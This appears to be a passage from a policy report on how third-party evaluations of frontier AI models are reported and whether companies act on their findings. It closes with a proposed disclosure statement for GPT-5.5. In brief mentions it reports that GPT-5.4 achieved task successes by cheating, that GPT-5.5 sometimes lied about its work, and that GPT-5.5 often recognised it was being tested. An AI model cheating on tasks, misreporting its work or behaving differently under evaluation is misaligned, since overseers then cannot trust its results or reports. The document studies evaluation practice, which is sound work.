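Three documents from 2025 and 2026 set out what a good evaluation report should contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured summary to accompany an evaluation. It would describe the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, their access and resources, and any independent review. It would also disclose who paid the evaluators and how the company selected them, which would help readers judge whether the company had picked a convenient tester. Evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

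Current reports score poorly on the items that reveal a company's influence. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for explaining what was tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. They scored only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks on review if it disclosed that no review took place and explained why. A company could likewise disclose that a domain was not tested and explain why.

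The second document, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), is a reporting standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for question-and-task tests of chemical and biological ability. A developer would have to state which version it tested, which safeguards were active, how people performed on the same test, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The developer would also have to report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what they meant. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, an independent body could see it and vouch for it instead.

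These demands go well beyond normal practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found seven STREAM criteria that none of the reports it examined met. For instance, no report gave an example question or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion about the model's abilities.

In the third document, its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's ability, and their checks for distorted results. In the playbook's example of why these checks matter, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after discounting successes the model had achieved by cheating.

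None of the three documents calls for a list of untested domains. An audit card might mention untested domains under limitations, but they are not among its six main features. STREAM covers how tests in one domain are reported, so a developer could meet every criterion for biology without mentioning that nobody tested for loss of control. The OpenAI playbook likewise applies to each evaluation separately. AEF-1, the standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access, payment and recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). These conditions protect an evaluator's independence during a test but do not ensure that a test takes place.

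*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to filling the gap. Its proposed audit report has a scope section where the auditor lists the risk categories assessed, any exclusions, and the reasons for those exclusions, such as limited resources or refused access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement of its boundary, overall result and limitations.

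Both are proposals, and an exclusion list from each auditor would not quite be enough. If SecureBio tests biology and Irregular tests cyber, each can report that it did not examine manipulation, but neither knows whether someone else did. Only the developer can see all the contracts, so the developer would have to publish the combined list. This would take little work and reveal few secrets, since the list could name a domain without describing any test. State disclosure laws currently require developers to disclose only the extent of outsiders' involvement.

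### Whether outside findings change decisions

More complete reporting is of limited use if companies ignore what outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to such findings. Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned identifiable models or developers, and might indicate a credible hazard under companies' own safety frameworks.

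For 179 of the adverse findings, the risk met the study's criteria for being significant. The researchers found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of these, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding for it. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

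The 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attention to it, or without saying who found it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests in which the UK and US institutes found problems that developers corrected before release. METR's questions led Anthropic to revise part of its 2025 sabotage assessment. Companies may also be more careful because they expect an outside test, an effect that counting responses can't detect.

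Still, a company that has acted on a finding can usually say so briefly and has reason to want the credit, so some of the silence probably reflects inaction. The study could also include only public findings, so it cannot show what happened to any that a company kept confidential.

The choice of domains also affects how a company responds, because its framework requires it to act only on results that cross a threshold. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 sometimes lied about its work, but OpenAI had set no threshold for lying, so its framework didn't require it to act. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport.

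### A more informative statement

A useful replacement for "externally evaluated" would name each domain, the tester, the version and the question, and then list the gaps. The public record on GPT-5.5 supports a statement like this:

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, outside evaluators tested early versions and final candidates for release. SecureBio tested two early versions for biological knowledge and practical skills, but did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals. CAISI tested whether the model could help biology experts. Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI measured the model's hacking ability, and UK AISI also found an attack that defeated its cyber safeguards. Apollo Research tested a version representative of the final model for deception, deliberate underperformance and the ability to sabotage, but the model often recognised that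 it was being tested. No public document reports an outside test for AI research automation, manipulation of the public, discrimination or psychological harm. The only reported tests for AI research automation are four that OpenAI ran itself.
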